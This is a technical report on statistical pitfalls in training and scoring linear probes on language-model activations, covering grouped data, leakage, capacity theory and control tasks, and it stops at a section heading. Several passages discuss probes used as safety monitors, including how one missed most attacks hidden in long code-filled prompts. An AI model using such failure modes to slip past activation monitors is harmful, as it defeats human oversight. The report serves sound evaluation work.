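# Statistical validity of linear probes on neural network activations when observations are dependent

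## Probes, held-out accuracy and the assumption of independence

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal state of a neural network to find out whether that state carries information about some property, such as a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement, or a user's intention to break into a computer. The network stays fixed during this training. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called the method a prominent way of analysing language models and reviewed its limitations. One statistical difficulty is that the usual way of scoring a probe treats the data points as independent, but in data from language models they often are not.

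### Activations and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The vector's length is its dimension, d. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, layers pass information to each other through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Its dimension is in the hundreds in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

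Part of that sum comes from other tokens. Components called attention heads read information from the residual stream of one token and write it into the residual stream of another. The activation at the two-hundredth token of an answer can therefore carry information from the question and from all the earlier tokens of the answer.

The standard probe on such a vector is logistic regression. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) gives the formula, which with the customary intercept b reads

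P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

x is the activation, y is the label (1 if the property is present, 0 if not), and w is a list of d weights. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training picks the w and b that minimize the average penalty on the training data, where the penalty is −log P for a case labelled 1 and −log(1 − P) for a case labelled 0. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes this method, applied to a single layer, as the baseline for monitoring a model through its activations.

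Linear probing goes back to image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several networks. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error on held-out images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Each row of their data was an image, whereas with language models the rows are often tokens, and a single answer can supply hundreds of them.

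### Held-out accuracy

A probe with thousands of weights can overfit its training data. Alain and Bengio warned that overfitting from too many features would make a probe's measurements meaningless, and they preferred validation loss to training loss. The usual safeguard is to train the probe on one part of the data and score it on the rest, the test set.

When data are scarce, k-fold cross-validation makes fuller use of them. The researcher divides the data into k parts (often five), trains the probe on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been the test set once. The reported score is typically the average over the k rounds.

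Accuracy is the share of test cases that the probe labels correctly. Usually, a case is labelled positive if the probe gives it a probability above 0.5. If 95% of cases are negative, a probe that always outputs "negative" is 95% accurate even though it doesn't distinguish the two classes. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The constant probe gets 0.5, which is chance level, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

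These numbers matter because the test cases stand in for cases on which the probe has not been tested. Generalizing from the test cases to new ones relies on the assumption of independence.

### Rows and observations

Two observations are independent if seeing one does not help someone who already knows the population predict the other. Formally, the probability of both together is the product of their separate probabilities. Two coin tosses are independent, but a thermometer reading helps predict the reading a minute later.

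Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations indicate that its answer will be correct. The researcher gives the model 50 questions, collects one response to each, and saves the activation at every token. Each response is 200 tokens long, so the data have 10,000 rows. Every row gets its response's label, which is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

The file has 10,000 labels, but they record the correctness of only 50 responses, because all 200 tokens in a response share one label. The activations are also dependent, since tokens of one response share a question, a subject and a style, and attention heads copy information among them. For judging whether correctness shows in the activations, the 10,000 tokens may be little more informative than 50 independent observations.

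If the researcher runs five-fold cross-validation and assigns rows to folds at random, each round trains on 8,000 rows and tests on 2,000. On average, 160 of the 200 tokens in each response are in the training set, and a test token that is not first or last in its response has a 96% chance of having at least one immediate neighbour there. A probe that has learned features peculiar to response 17 can therefore label that response's test tokens correctly without having found any general sign of correctness.

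How much evidence the 10,000 rows provide depends on what the probe predicts. If the label were "this token is a noun", it would vary within each response, and 200 tokens from one response would provide much more evidence than one independent observation, though probably less than 200. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the dependent ones.

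A group is a set of data points that share a source. The response is the obvious group in the example, but one dataset can contain several kinds of group at once. Ten responses sampled from the same prompt are related, and twenty questions about the same person or city share whatever the model represents about that entity. Data points can also be related because they share a word. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), which probes relations such as part to whole between pairs of words, keeps both "body" and "bodies" out of the test set if either occurs in training.

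Other groups come from the way researchers build datasets. Some researchers write a text and then edit it to flip the label, which yields two nearly identical rows with opposite labels. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of this kind. Near-duplicates can also arise by accident, or when one dataset supplies the raw material for another. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) checked 2,147 long prompts containing cyberattack requests and found that 1,711 of them matched requests in the short-prompt training data. They removed those rows, which left 436.

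Time is another source of dependence. An agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, produces a trajectory in which each step builds on the last. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe on 116,589 labelled chunks of such trajectories, drawn from 6,282 conversations in 3,619 groups of related conversations. One synthetic portion of the test set had 37,963 chunks but only 290 groups, or about 131 chunks per group. Brain recordings have the same problem, because measurements taken moments apart resemble each other whatever the person is seeing or doing.

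### Three kinds of harm

Dependence can damage a probing result in three ways, and a remedy for one does not automatically cure the others.

The accuracy itself can be wrong because of leakage, which occurs when information about test points reaches the probe through related training points. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained a probe to tell which of two replies people preferred. Each pair of replies gave two rows, the difference between their activations and the same difference with its sign reversed. The random split ignored this pairing, so test rows were exact sign-reversed copies of training rows, and the probe scored 84.5%. The score at the same point in the network was 61.5% after the study kept every pair on one side of the split and also fixed a fault in how the text was truncated. Leakage usually inflates accuracy, but with edited pairs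 it can also push accuracy below chance.

Error bars can be too narrow even when nothing leaks. Say the researcher tests the probe on 50 new questions, again with 200 tokens per response, and it labels 70% of the 10,000 tokens correctly. The textbook standard error for a proportion p from n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 10,000, that is about 0.46 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from 69.1% to 70.9%. But suppose the probe gets each response either entirely right or entirely wrong. Then 70% means 35 responses out of 50, the standard error is 6.5 points, and the interval runs from about 57% to 83%. The first interval is too narrow by a factor of 14, the square root of 200. Real probes fall between these extremes.

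Real probes' verdicts do cluster by conversation. At one setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe raised a false alarm on 0.80% of harmless chunks in wholly harmless conversations, but on 21.0% of harmless chunks in conversations that contained harm elsewhere. Faulty labels may explain some of that gap, since a manual check found that many of the flagged chunks did look harmful, but the errors are unevenly distributed either way. For their main test set, Alfano and colleagues computed standard errors by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related conversations. They note that these standard errors still don't account for dependence between the recorded groups or uncertainty from training the probe.

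Error bars can also measure a different uncertainty from the one a reader expects. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best. Their error bars for probes show how much the result would vary with another 100 starting points, and do not include the noise from a finite test set. For the language model they compared with the probes as a classifier, they calculated error bars on each test set with the textbook formula. One of those test sets has 17,108 jailbreak prompts, made by applying a list of disguises to a far smaller set of harmful requests, and the formula treats each disguised version as an independent observation.

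Finally, the null distribution can be wrong. To judge whether a probe's accuracy beats chance, researchers compare it with the scores that the same analysis produces when labels and activations are unrelated. They often generate these scores by shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis. Shuffling all 10,000 token labels separately breaks the link between labels and activations, but it also gives different labels to tokens from the same response, which should share one. The simulated scores then cluster too tightly around 50%. If the tokens were independent, chance scores would have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and an accuracy of 55% would be ten standard deviations above chance. If the tokens come from 50 responses, and the probe classifies each response's tokens either all correctly or all incorrectly, the standard deviation is about 7 points, and 55% is less than one standard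 deviation above chance. If tokens from the same response also appear in both the training and test sets, a probe that recognises responses can score well above 50% even when the response labels are arbitrary, so the correct null distribution is no longer centred on 50%.

### Accuracy for which new cases?

Held-out accuracy estimates a probe's accuracy on some population of new cases, and it means little until the researcher names that population. Whether a split is right depends on which population that is, and the running example has several candidates.

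The new cases could be further tokens from the same 50 responses. A researcher might want this if annotators had labelled only some of the tokens and the probe was to label the rest. The random split of rows is then a reasonable choice, and the high accuracy it gives is a fair estimate for the unlabelled tokens. The new cases could also be new responses to the same 50 questions, responses to new questions, or responses to questions about entities that never occur in training. Each of these populations lacks something the probe could have relied on in the previous one, so accuracy will usually fall from one to the next. The example data has only one response per question, so holding out a response also holds out its question, and accuracy on new responses to the same questions cannot be measured separately from accuracy on new questions.

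Most published claims about probes concern the later populations. For example, the claim that a model represents whether it is right is about questions in general, so a random split of tokens does not test it. A split that keeps all members of a group on the same side can test the claim, provided the groups are the units the claim generalizes over.

The choice now matters in practice because developers use probes to guard deployed systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production-grade safeguard whose first stage is a linear probe. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents open-source software that runs probes during text generation and lets a probe stop a request before the next token. Work by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed the probes that now screen for misuse in public versions of Gemini. For probes like these, the population of interest is the traffic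 that arrives after launch.

Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between training, validation and test data, and they chose test sets that differed from the training data. Their simplest linear probe averages its score over all the tokens of a prompt. When trained without long prompts, it missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of code. A more elaborate probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 9.98% of the short attacks and 87.88% of the long ones. Leakage does not explain these results. A grouped split of the short prompts would have given a sound estimate of performance on new short prompts, but it would not have revealed the failure on long ones.

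## Why a linear probe can recognise which group a data point came from

In the example with 50 responses of 200 tokens each, a random split of the tokens lets a probe succeed by recognising responses instead of correctness. The probe can do this if each response's tokens occupy a separate region of activation space and training can find a boundary that separates the regions of correct responses from those of incorrect ones.

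A linear probe's boundary is a flat surface. Such a surface is far more flexible in the hundreds or thousands of dimensions that activations have than in two or three, where it can't sort 50 scattered regions according to an arbitrary list of labels.

### How many points a linear boundary can split

Thomas Cover calculated this flexibility in 1965. Take p points in d dimensions and give each one of two labels. There are 2^p ways to do so. A boundary through the origin, which corresponds to a probe without an intercept, can reproduce

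C(p, d) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose d−1)]

of them. The formula holds for points in general position, which means that in any set of d or fewer points, none is a weighted sum of the others. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution practically always meet this condition. An intercept acts like one extra dimension.

The proof adds one point at a time, as Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019) explain in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*. Suppose a boundary can reproduce C(p, d) labellings of the first p points, and a new point is added. For some of those labellings, a boundary that reproduces the labelling can also pass through the new point. Tilting that boundary slightly puts the new point on either side without moving any other point across, so each of these labellings gives two. Each remaining labelling fixes the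 side of the new point, so it gives only one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p, d−1) labellings double, and C(p+1, d) = C(p, d) + C(p, d−1). Repeating this step from a single point, which can have either label, gives the formula.

With four points in two dimensions, for example, a boundary through the origin can reproduce 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. In general, it can reproduce every labelling when the number of points p is no larger than the dimension d, and exactly half of them when p = 2d. Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, uses this halfway point to define the capacity of a linear classifier. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) also gives 2d as the expected maximum number of randomly labelled points that a linear boundary can separate.

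In high dimensions, the share of labellings that a linear boundary can reproduce falls abruptly as the number of points, p, passes 2d. That share equals the probability that p − 1 fair coin tosses give fewer than d heads. For d = 1,536, it is above 99.9% with 2,900 points, 50% with 3,072 and below 0.1% with 3,250. Fifty points are far below the limit, so a linear boundary can reproduce any labelling of them.

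Cover's count concerns fitting, and fitting arbitrary labels on unrelated points does not help a probe predict the labels of new ones. If someone labels 50 unrelated points by coin toss, a probe can fit all 50 labels and will still be right only half the time on a fifty-first point. Grouped data differ because a new point from an old group has the same label that the probe has already fitted to other points in that group.

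### From points to clouds

For the labels to carry over to group members absent from training, the boundary has to keep all members of a group on the same side. The relevant quantity is therefore the number of whole clouds of points that a boundary can separate into two classes, however the labels are assigned to the clouds.

Rotondo and colleagues begin with pairs of points that must share a label. They measure how alike the two members are by their overlap s, which is the cosine of the angle between them. In high dimensions, a boundary can typically split α × d randomly labelled pairs, where

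α = 2 / (3 − 2Ψ) and Ψ = (2/π) × arctan √((1 + s)/(1 − s)).

Ψ is the probability that a random boundary leaves both members of a pair on the same side. If the members are unrelated (s = 0), the limit α is 1 pair per dimension, so d dimensions allow d pairs, or 2d points, as in Cover's result. The limit rises to 1.2 pairs per dimension at an overlap of 0.5 and to about 1.55 at 0.9. It is 2 when the members coincide, because each pair is then a single point. Linear classifiers that Rotondo and colleagues trained on random pairs matched the theory closely.

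Their formula for groups of k points has a simple structure. Rearranged, it reads

1/α = 1/2 + (1 − Ψ₂) + (1 − Ψ₃) + … + (1 − Ψₖ),

where Ψₗ is the probability that a random boundary keeps the l-th point with the others, given that it has kept the first l − 1 together. Each additional point costs capacity only in proportion to its chance of straying. Once a response has contributed many similar tokens, another one costs almost nothing.

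Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, treat clouds with infinitely many points. They studied them to understand how a brain area could recognise an object from any angle, since all views of one object form a cloud of neural responses. Let each cloud vary internally in m directions. If the clouds are tiny, they behave like points and the limit is 2d clouds. If they are enormous, the weight vector w must be perpendicular to every direction in which any cloud varies, or some members would end up on the wrong side. G clouds then use up G × m dimensions, and the boundary has to split the G centres in the d − Gm dimensions that remain. Setting G = 2(d − Gm) gives G = 2d/(1 + 2m). The true limit lies between these extremes:

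2d/(1 + 2m) ≤ G ≤ 2d.

The limit on the number of clouds grows in proportion to d, however many points each cloud contains. For d = 1,536 and clouds that vary in 10 directions, it lies between 146 and 3,072. Fifty clouds are below the lower bound if each varies in no more than 30 directions. A 200-token response can vary in up to 199 directions, so this worst-case guarantee may not cover it. Whether a probe can separate real responses depends on how large the variation within each response is compared with the distance to the others.

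These results assume that the clouds lie in random positions relative to each other, but responses to similar questions probably resemble each other. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung, 2022) calculates how correlation changes the limit for spherical clouds. Correlation between the centres lowers capacity by leaving less distance between clouds, and capacity falls to zero when the centres are fully correlated. Correlation between the axes, the directions in which each cloud varies, raises capacity because a boundary parallel to the shared directions avoids the variation inside many clouds at once. When the axes are fully correlated, the clouds are as easy to split as single points.

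When the boundary needs no safety margin, the two effects enter the formula only through the ratio

r√(1 − λ) / (r₀√(1 − ψ)),

where r is the radius of the clouds, r₀ the typical distance of their centres from the origin, λ the correlation between axes and ψ the correlation between centres. A centre correlation of 0.75 therefore has the same effect as doubling every cloud's radius, and an axis correlation of 0.75 the same effect as halving it. Both kinds may well occur in language models. Answers about one school subject share vocabulary, which would bring their centres together. A token's part of speech probably shifts the activation in a similar way in every answer, which would align the axes.

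Tyulmankov reports, by contrast, that correlated patterns raise capacity. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner first derived this result, for patterns whose labels were also skewed towards one value. Skewed labels are easier to fit, and Chung and colleagues note that the capacity for random points rises dramatically when one label is very rare. A probe can therefore memorise the few wrong responses even more easily in a dataset where the model almost always answers correctly.

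### A toy model of group recognition

Capacity determines when a perfect split is possible, but it does not measure how accurate an ordinary probe will be on unseen members of groups in its training data. The toy model below estimates that accuracy. It is an illustration made for this report, not a published result.

Let every activation be the sum of a group centre and noise, x = c + e. Each coordinate of a centre is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ρ, and each coordinate of the noise has variance 1 − ρ. The total variance is 1 in every direction, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of that variance that lies between groups. There are G groups of equal size. Each group gets a label y of +1 or −1 by coin toss, which all its members share, and about half the groups get each label. The activations are related to the labels only through group identity.

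The probe is the simplest one available. It takes the average activation of the positive training points, subtracts the average of the negative ones, and uses the difference as its weight vector w. It then labels a new point by the sign of w·x. If the groups are large, the noise averages out within each group and only the centres remain. Up to a constant factor, which does not affect the sign,

w = y₁c₁ + y₂c₂ + … + y_G c_G.

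Now take an unseen member of group j, x = cⱼ + e. Its score w·x has three parts:

- The group's own contribution is yⱼ(cⱼ·cⱼ). This is yⱼ times a sum of d squared numbers that average ρ, so it is close to yⱼρd and always has the correct sign.
- The other G − 1 centres contribute terms of the form y(c·cⱼ). Each is a sum of d products of independent numbers, with mean 0 and variance ρ²d. Together they have a variance of about Gρ²d.
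- The noise in the new point contributes a term y(c·e) for each of the G centres, with variance ρ(1 − ρ)d. Together these have a variance of Gρ(1 − ρ)d.

The interference from other centres and the noise add up to a variance of Gρ²d + Gρ(1 − ρ)d = Gρd. The score is therefore roughly normal, with a mean of ρd in the correct direction and a standard deviation of √(Gρd). Dividing one by the other gives √(ρd/G), so

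accuracy on unseen members ≈ Φ(√(ρd/G)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

A new group's centre is not part of w, so the group's own contribution is missing for its members. Only the interference and the noise remain, and these are equally likely to be positive or negative, so accuracy is 50%.

Dimension matters because the group's own contribution grows in proportion to d, while the random terms grow only with √d. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so one weight vector can combine many group centres with little interference. Suppose ρ = 0.2, so that a fifth of the variance lies between groups. With d = 1,536 and 50 groups, the probe labels about 99% of unseen members correctly, even though the labels came from coin tosses. With 5,000 groups, well above the limit of 3,072 points, no boundary can fit such labels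 perfectly, but accuracy is still about 60%. Bringing accuracy down to 51% would take about 490,000 groups.

The formula does not include the number of points per group. Smaller groups need a correction, because the average of n training points differs from the group's true centre by noise with variance (1 − ρ)/n in each coordinate. With 160 training tokens per response, this noise adds only 0.005 to the centre's variance of 0.2. Longer responses would enlarge the dataset but barely change the leakage, whereas more responses would reduce it.

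Neuroscientists have used similar formulas to predict how well a classifier recognises new examples of a category after seeing only a few. *When predict can also explain* (2024) applies one to a difference-of-means classifier, and the error rate is again the tail of a normal distribution beyond a signal-to-noise ratio. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* describes a more general version by Sorscher and colleagues, which also covers unequal spreads and overlap between the directions in which two categories vary. Recognising new members of known categories is the goal in this literature, but the same ability is a source of error for a probe that is supposed to generalise to new responses.

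### Unequal variance and effective dimension

The toy model assumes equal variance in all directions, which real activations don't have. Let direction i have total variance λᵢ, with the same share ρ of it between groups. The group's own contribution is then about ρ(λ₁ + … + λ_d), and the variance of the interference and noise is Gρ(λ₁² + … + λ_d²). The accuracy formula keeps its form if the following quantity replaces d:

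(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

This is the participation ratio, a standard measure of effective dimension. It equals d when all variances are equal and 1 when all the variance lies in one direction. Unequal variances lower it because the denominator squares them, which gives the largest ones most of the weight. A direction with very large variance adds a lot of interference to the score, which obscures the small, consistent contributions from the other directions. If one direction has half of the total variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed 4, however many dimensions the activation has.

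With ρ = 0.2, 50 groups and an effective dimension of 100, accuracy on unseen members is about 74%, compared with 99% for 1,536 directions of equal variance. Measured effective dimensions can be lower than 100. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) trained several 12-layer language models with 768-dimensional activations, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The participation ratio of their activations, a measure of effective dimension, dropped to roughly 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. For participation ratios of 10 and 70, the formula gives accuracies of about 58% and 70%.

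Middle layers may still be unsafe when the probe is a logistic regression. The participation ratio governs the difference-of-means probe because that probe uses each direction at its natural scale. Logistic regression can give a small weight to a direction with huge variance and a large weight to one with little variance. This makes little difference in the equal-variance model, but when variances are very unequal, it can recover most of the group information that the difference of means loses.

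The theory of capacity supports this. If all points lie in a subspace, Cover's theorem applies with the dimension of the subspace in place of d, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) points out. *Perceptron capacity revisited* (Shinzato and Kabashima, 2007) analysed random labels on points that span only some of the available dimensions. The capacity was twice the number of dimensions spanned, however the variance was distributed among them, and simulations in up to 40 dimensions agreed. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extended the theory to data made of several low-dimensional pieces, which may be curved. The capacity is then twice the dimension of the smallest flat space that a piece spans. A curved piece can span many more dimensions than its own dimension, so a linear boundary may still be able to separate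 many randomly labelled points even when the data have few underlying degrees of freedom.

Capacity in this sense allows the boundary to pass arbitrarily close to the points. A probe that has to cope with noise in unseen tokens needs some distance between the boundary and the points, and Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, gives Gardner's formula for how much this reduces capacity. When every coordinate has variance 1 and every point must lie at least one unit from the boundary, capacity falls from 2 points per dimension to about 0.52, which is still about 800 points for d = 1,536. Most practical probes also penalise large weights, which restricts how far they can amplify directions with low variance. The effective dimension for such a probe should therefore lie between the participation ratio and the full number of dimensions the data span.

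Measurements on real models are consistent with this. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for grammatical features such as tense and number. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a few coordinates reached values of about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, and a handful of directions accounted for nearly all the variance. Linear probes were still accurate in models whose variance was concentrated in this way. If a probe can detect grammatical number despite such outliers, it can presumably also detect features specific to an individual response.

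### Fifty responses from a real model

One researcher tested whether a linear probe can recognise which response a token came from. R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 1,536-dimensional activations, answered 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. The researcher saved the layer 10 activation for every token, which gave over 10,000 rows, and labelled each row with its response. Logistic regression then predicted the source of held-out tokens in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. It was right more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

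This number was so high that the researcher worried about an error in the analysis. A random forest, a classifier combining many decision trees, reached 65% on the same task. The researcher considered this figure, which is more than 30 times chance, more believable and sufficient to make the same point.

The gap between the two classifiers could arise even if the higher figure is correct. A decision tree usually splits on one coordinate at a time, while logistic regression adds up evidence from all 1,536. In the toy model, a group's identity is spread thinly over all directions, which gives a classifier that sums over them a clear advantage. The comparison was a single informal test on one layer of one model, so the exact accuracy is less certain than the conclusion that responses are easy to tell apart.

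It is also uncertain how the probe recognises which response a token came from. The responses dealt with different questions, so the probe could partly be recognising the topic. It could also be relying on neighbouring tokens in the training set, whose activations are very similar. The toy model leaves out this second effect because it treats all tokens of a response as equally related, however far apart they are.

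Identifying which response a data point came from is also easier than reproducing an arbitrary binary labelling of the responses, because a probe that identifies responses has a separate weight vector for each of the 50. In the toy model with an effective dimension of 100, ρ = 0.2 and 50 groups, a classifier that assigns each point to the nearest group centre identifies the correct group about 99% of the time. The difference-of-means probe, which has to fit 50 random binary labels with one weight vector, gets 74%. An accuracy of 90% at identifying responses therefore does not imply 90% on arbitrary binary labels. To measure accuracy on arbitrary labels directly, one can assign a random label to each whole group and train the probe on those labels. Control tasks apply the same idea to words.

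### A probe for correct answers

Suppose the researcher now trains a probe on the same tokens to predict whether the model's final answer will be correct. A probe that can recognise which response a token came from can fit the 50 labels by memorising the outcome of each response, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

In the toy model with 1,536 equal directions, a probe reaches about 99% accuracy when tokens are split at random into training and test sets, even if the activations contain no information about correctness. The same probe would score 50% on responses to new questions. A reader who saw only the first number would probably conclude that the activations do contain information about correctness.

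Group recognition can also hide a signal that exists. Extend the toy model so that correct and incorrect responses differ on average by 2a along one direction, in units of the standard deviation. A probe that used only this direction would have an accuracy of Φ(a), which is 84% for a = 1. The difference-of-means probe picks up the real signal and the group centres together. The same steps as before give its accuracy:

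- on unseen tokens of training responses, Φ(√(a² + ρd/G))
- on new responses, Φ(a² / √(a² + ρd/G)).

For a = 1, ρ = 0.2, d = 1,536 and G = 50, accuracy is over 99% on a random split and about 65% on new responses, so the random split overstates accuracy on new responses by about 35 points. The 65% also understates how clearly correctness shows in the activations, because most of the weight vector is specific to the 50 training responses and acts as noise on any other response. With 5,000 responses, the two accuracies are about 85% and 83%, close to the 84% that the signal allows.

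Keeping each response entirely in the training set or the test set removes the first error, because accuracy is then measured on new responses. It does not change what the probe learns from the training responses. A low score on new responses can therefore mean that correctness is absent from the activations, or that 50 responses are too few for the probe to separate correctness from the other differences between responses.

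## Control tasks: random labels given to whole word types

Researchers can measure how much a probe gains from recognising groups by retraining it on random labels given to whole groups, as in the toy model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, with each word type as a group.

### How a control task works

The word type "walk" may occur hundreds of times in a collection of sentences. Suppose a probe is trained to predict each word's part of speech and then tested on new sentences. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so the probe can learn that "walk" is usually a verb and label most new occurrences correctly, even if the activations carry no information about the word's role in the sentence.

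Hewitt and Liang's data had 45 part-of-speech tags. For each word type they drew one tag at random, in proportion to how often the tag occurs in real text. Every occurrence of the word then inherits that tag. If "walk" draws "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence, in both training and test data. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels, and defined

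selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Their second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the noun that an adjective modifies. The answer is a position in the sentence, so a random answer has to be valid in sentences of any length. Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word type one of three rules: the answer is always the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last word.

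The control works only because all occurrences of a word share a label. If each occurrence had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on held-out data. Selectivity would then equal accuracy above chance and would not detect memorisation. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes control tasks only as random labels on inputs, without mentioning that occurrences of a word share a label.

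### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. Transformers have since replaced such models, so the numbers are dated, but they still show how the measure behaves. The dependency task uses a bilinear probe in place of a linear one, multiplying the activations of two words through a single weight matrix. The other probes in the table are small neural networks with one hidden layer.

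| Task | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
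| Dependency | Bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The linear probe and the large hidden-layer probe are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the hidden-layer probe learns arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones. On the dependency task, it is slightly more accurate on the random rules than on English grammar. Linear probes memorise less, but their 71.2% accuracy on random tags is still high. This is consistent with the geometry of high-dimensional activations, where even a flat boundary can separate many arbitrarily labelled groups.

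Some forms of regularisation, which restricts what a probe can learn, raised selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training and was the most popular form at the time, did little to improve the selectivity of the hidden-layer probes but more than doubled that of the bilinear probe. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also raised selectivity at some settings. Training on fewer sentences raised it on parts of speech but made the dependency probes much less accurate.

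Researchers usually choose the strength of regularisation by its effect on held-out accuracy. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can close the gap between training and test accuracy without becoming selective. When the same words occur in both the training and test sets, memorised labels are often correct on the test set too, so choosing regularisation by test accuracy does not discourage memorisation.

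### The lookup-table objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the best possible solution to a control task has no learned parameters at all. It is a lookup table. If a test word occurs in the training data, the table returns the label it had there. Otherwise it returns the most common label. Its accuracy is

1 − (share of test words that are new) × (error rate of always guessing the most common label).

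Suppose 3% of the test words are new and the most common label covers 14% of the test data. The table's accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.86, or about 97.4%. If 30% of the words are new, its accuracy is 74.2%. A probe that memorised perfectly and had 95% accuracy on the real task would have a selectivity of −2.4 points on the first dataset and 20.8 on the second, even though it memorised equally well on both.

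Hewitt and Liang noted this ceiling themselves. The control is still useful because a probe receives an activation rather than the word, and must recover the word's identity before applying a memorised label. How far control accuracy falls below the ceiling indicates how hard that is for the probe. But control accuracies from different datasets are comparable only if the share of new words is similar, so it makes sense to report the ceiling next to the control accuracy.

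Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, show both extremes in the Pythia language models. In their grammatical tasks, the same words appear in the training and test data, so the control probe can memorise their labels. In their tasks about the frequency of words and word sequences, the test set contains only words or sequences that are absent from the training set. Memorising labels then doesn't help the control probe, and its R², the share of variance it explains, is below zero, which is worse than always predicting the mean. Subtracting this negative number makes selectivity higher than the real probe's score, so the raw score is easier to interpret for these tasks.

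Pimentel and colleagues also defended memorisation, arguing that knowing words is part of knowing a language and that choosing probes for high selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising words. They recommend using the most accurate probe, since it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. Whether memorisation is a fault depends on which new cases the claim covers. It is a fault if the claim is that the network represents nouns as a category, because that claim also covers nouns the probe has never seen.

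They also object that control tasks ignore ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same label, so memorising words helps more on the control than on the real task. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity throughout training when they probed how far a word is from the word it depends on and how deep it sits in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both properties vary with the sentence, whereas the control labels depend only on the word, which is easy to read from the activation. Accuracy on the real tasks still rose during training, so negative selectivity did not mean that the network had learned nothing about these properties.

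Pimentel and colleagues instead kept the real labels and compared the activations with vectors that encode only the word's identity. For English, they estimated that the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits with no input, 0.39 bits given fastText vectors, which are the same for every occurrence of a word, and 0.23 bits given activations from multilingual BERT, an early transformer. Context therefore added 0.16 bits of information, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. Word identity can evidently account for most of a part-of-speech probe's success.

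### Why control accuracy also depends on the network

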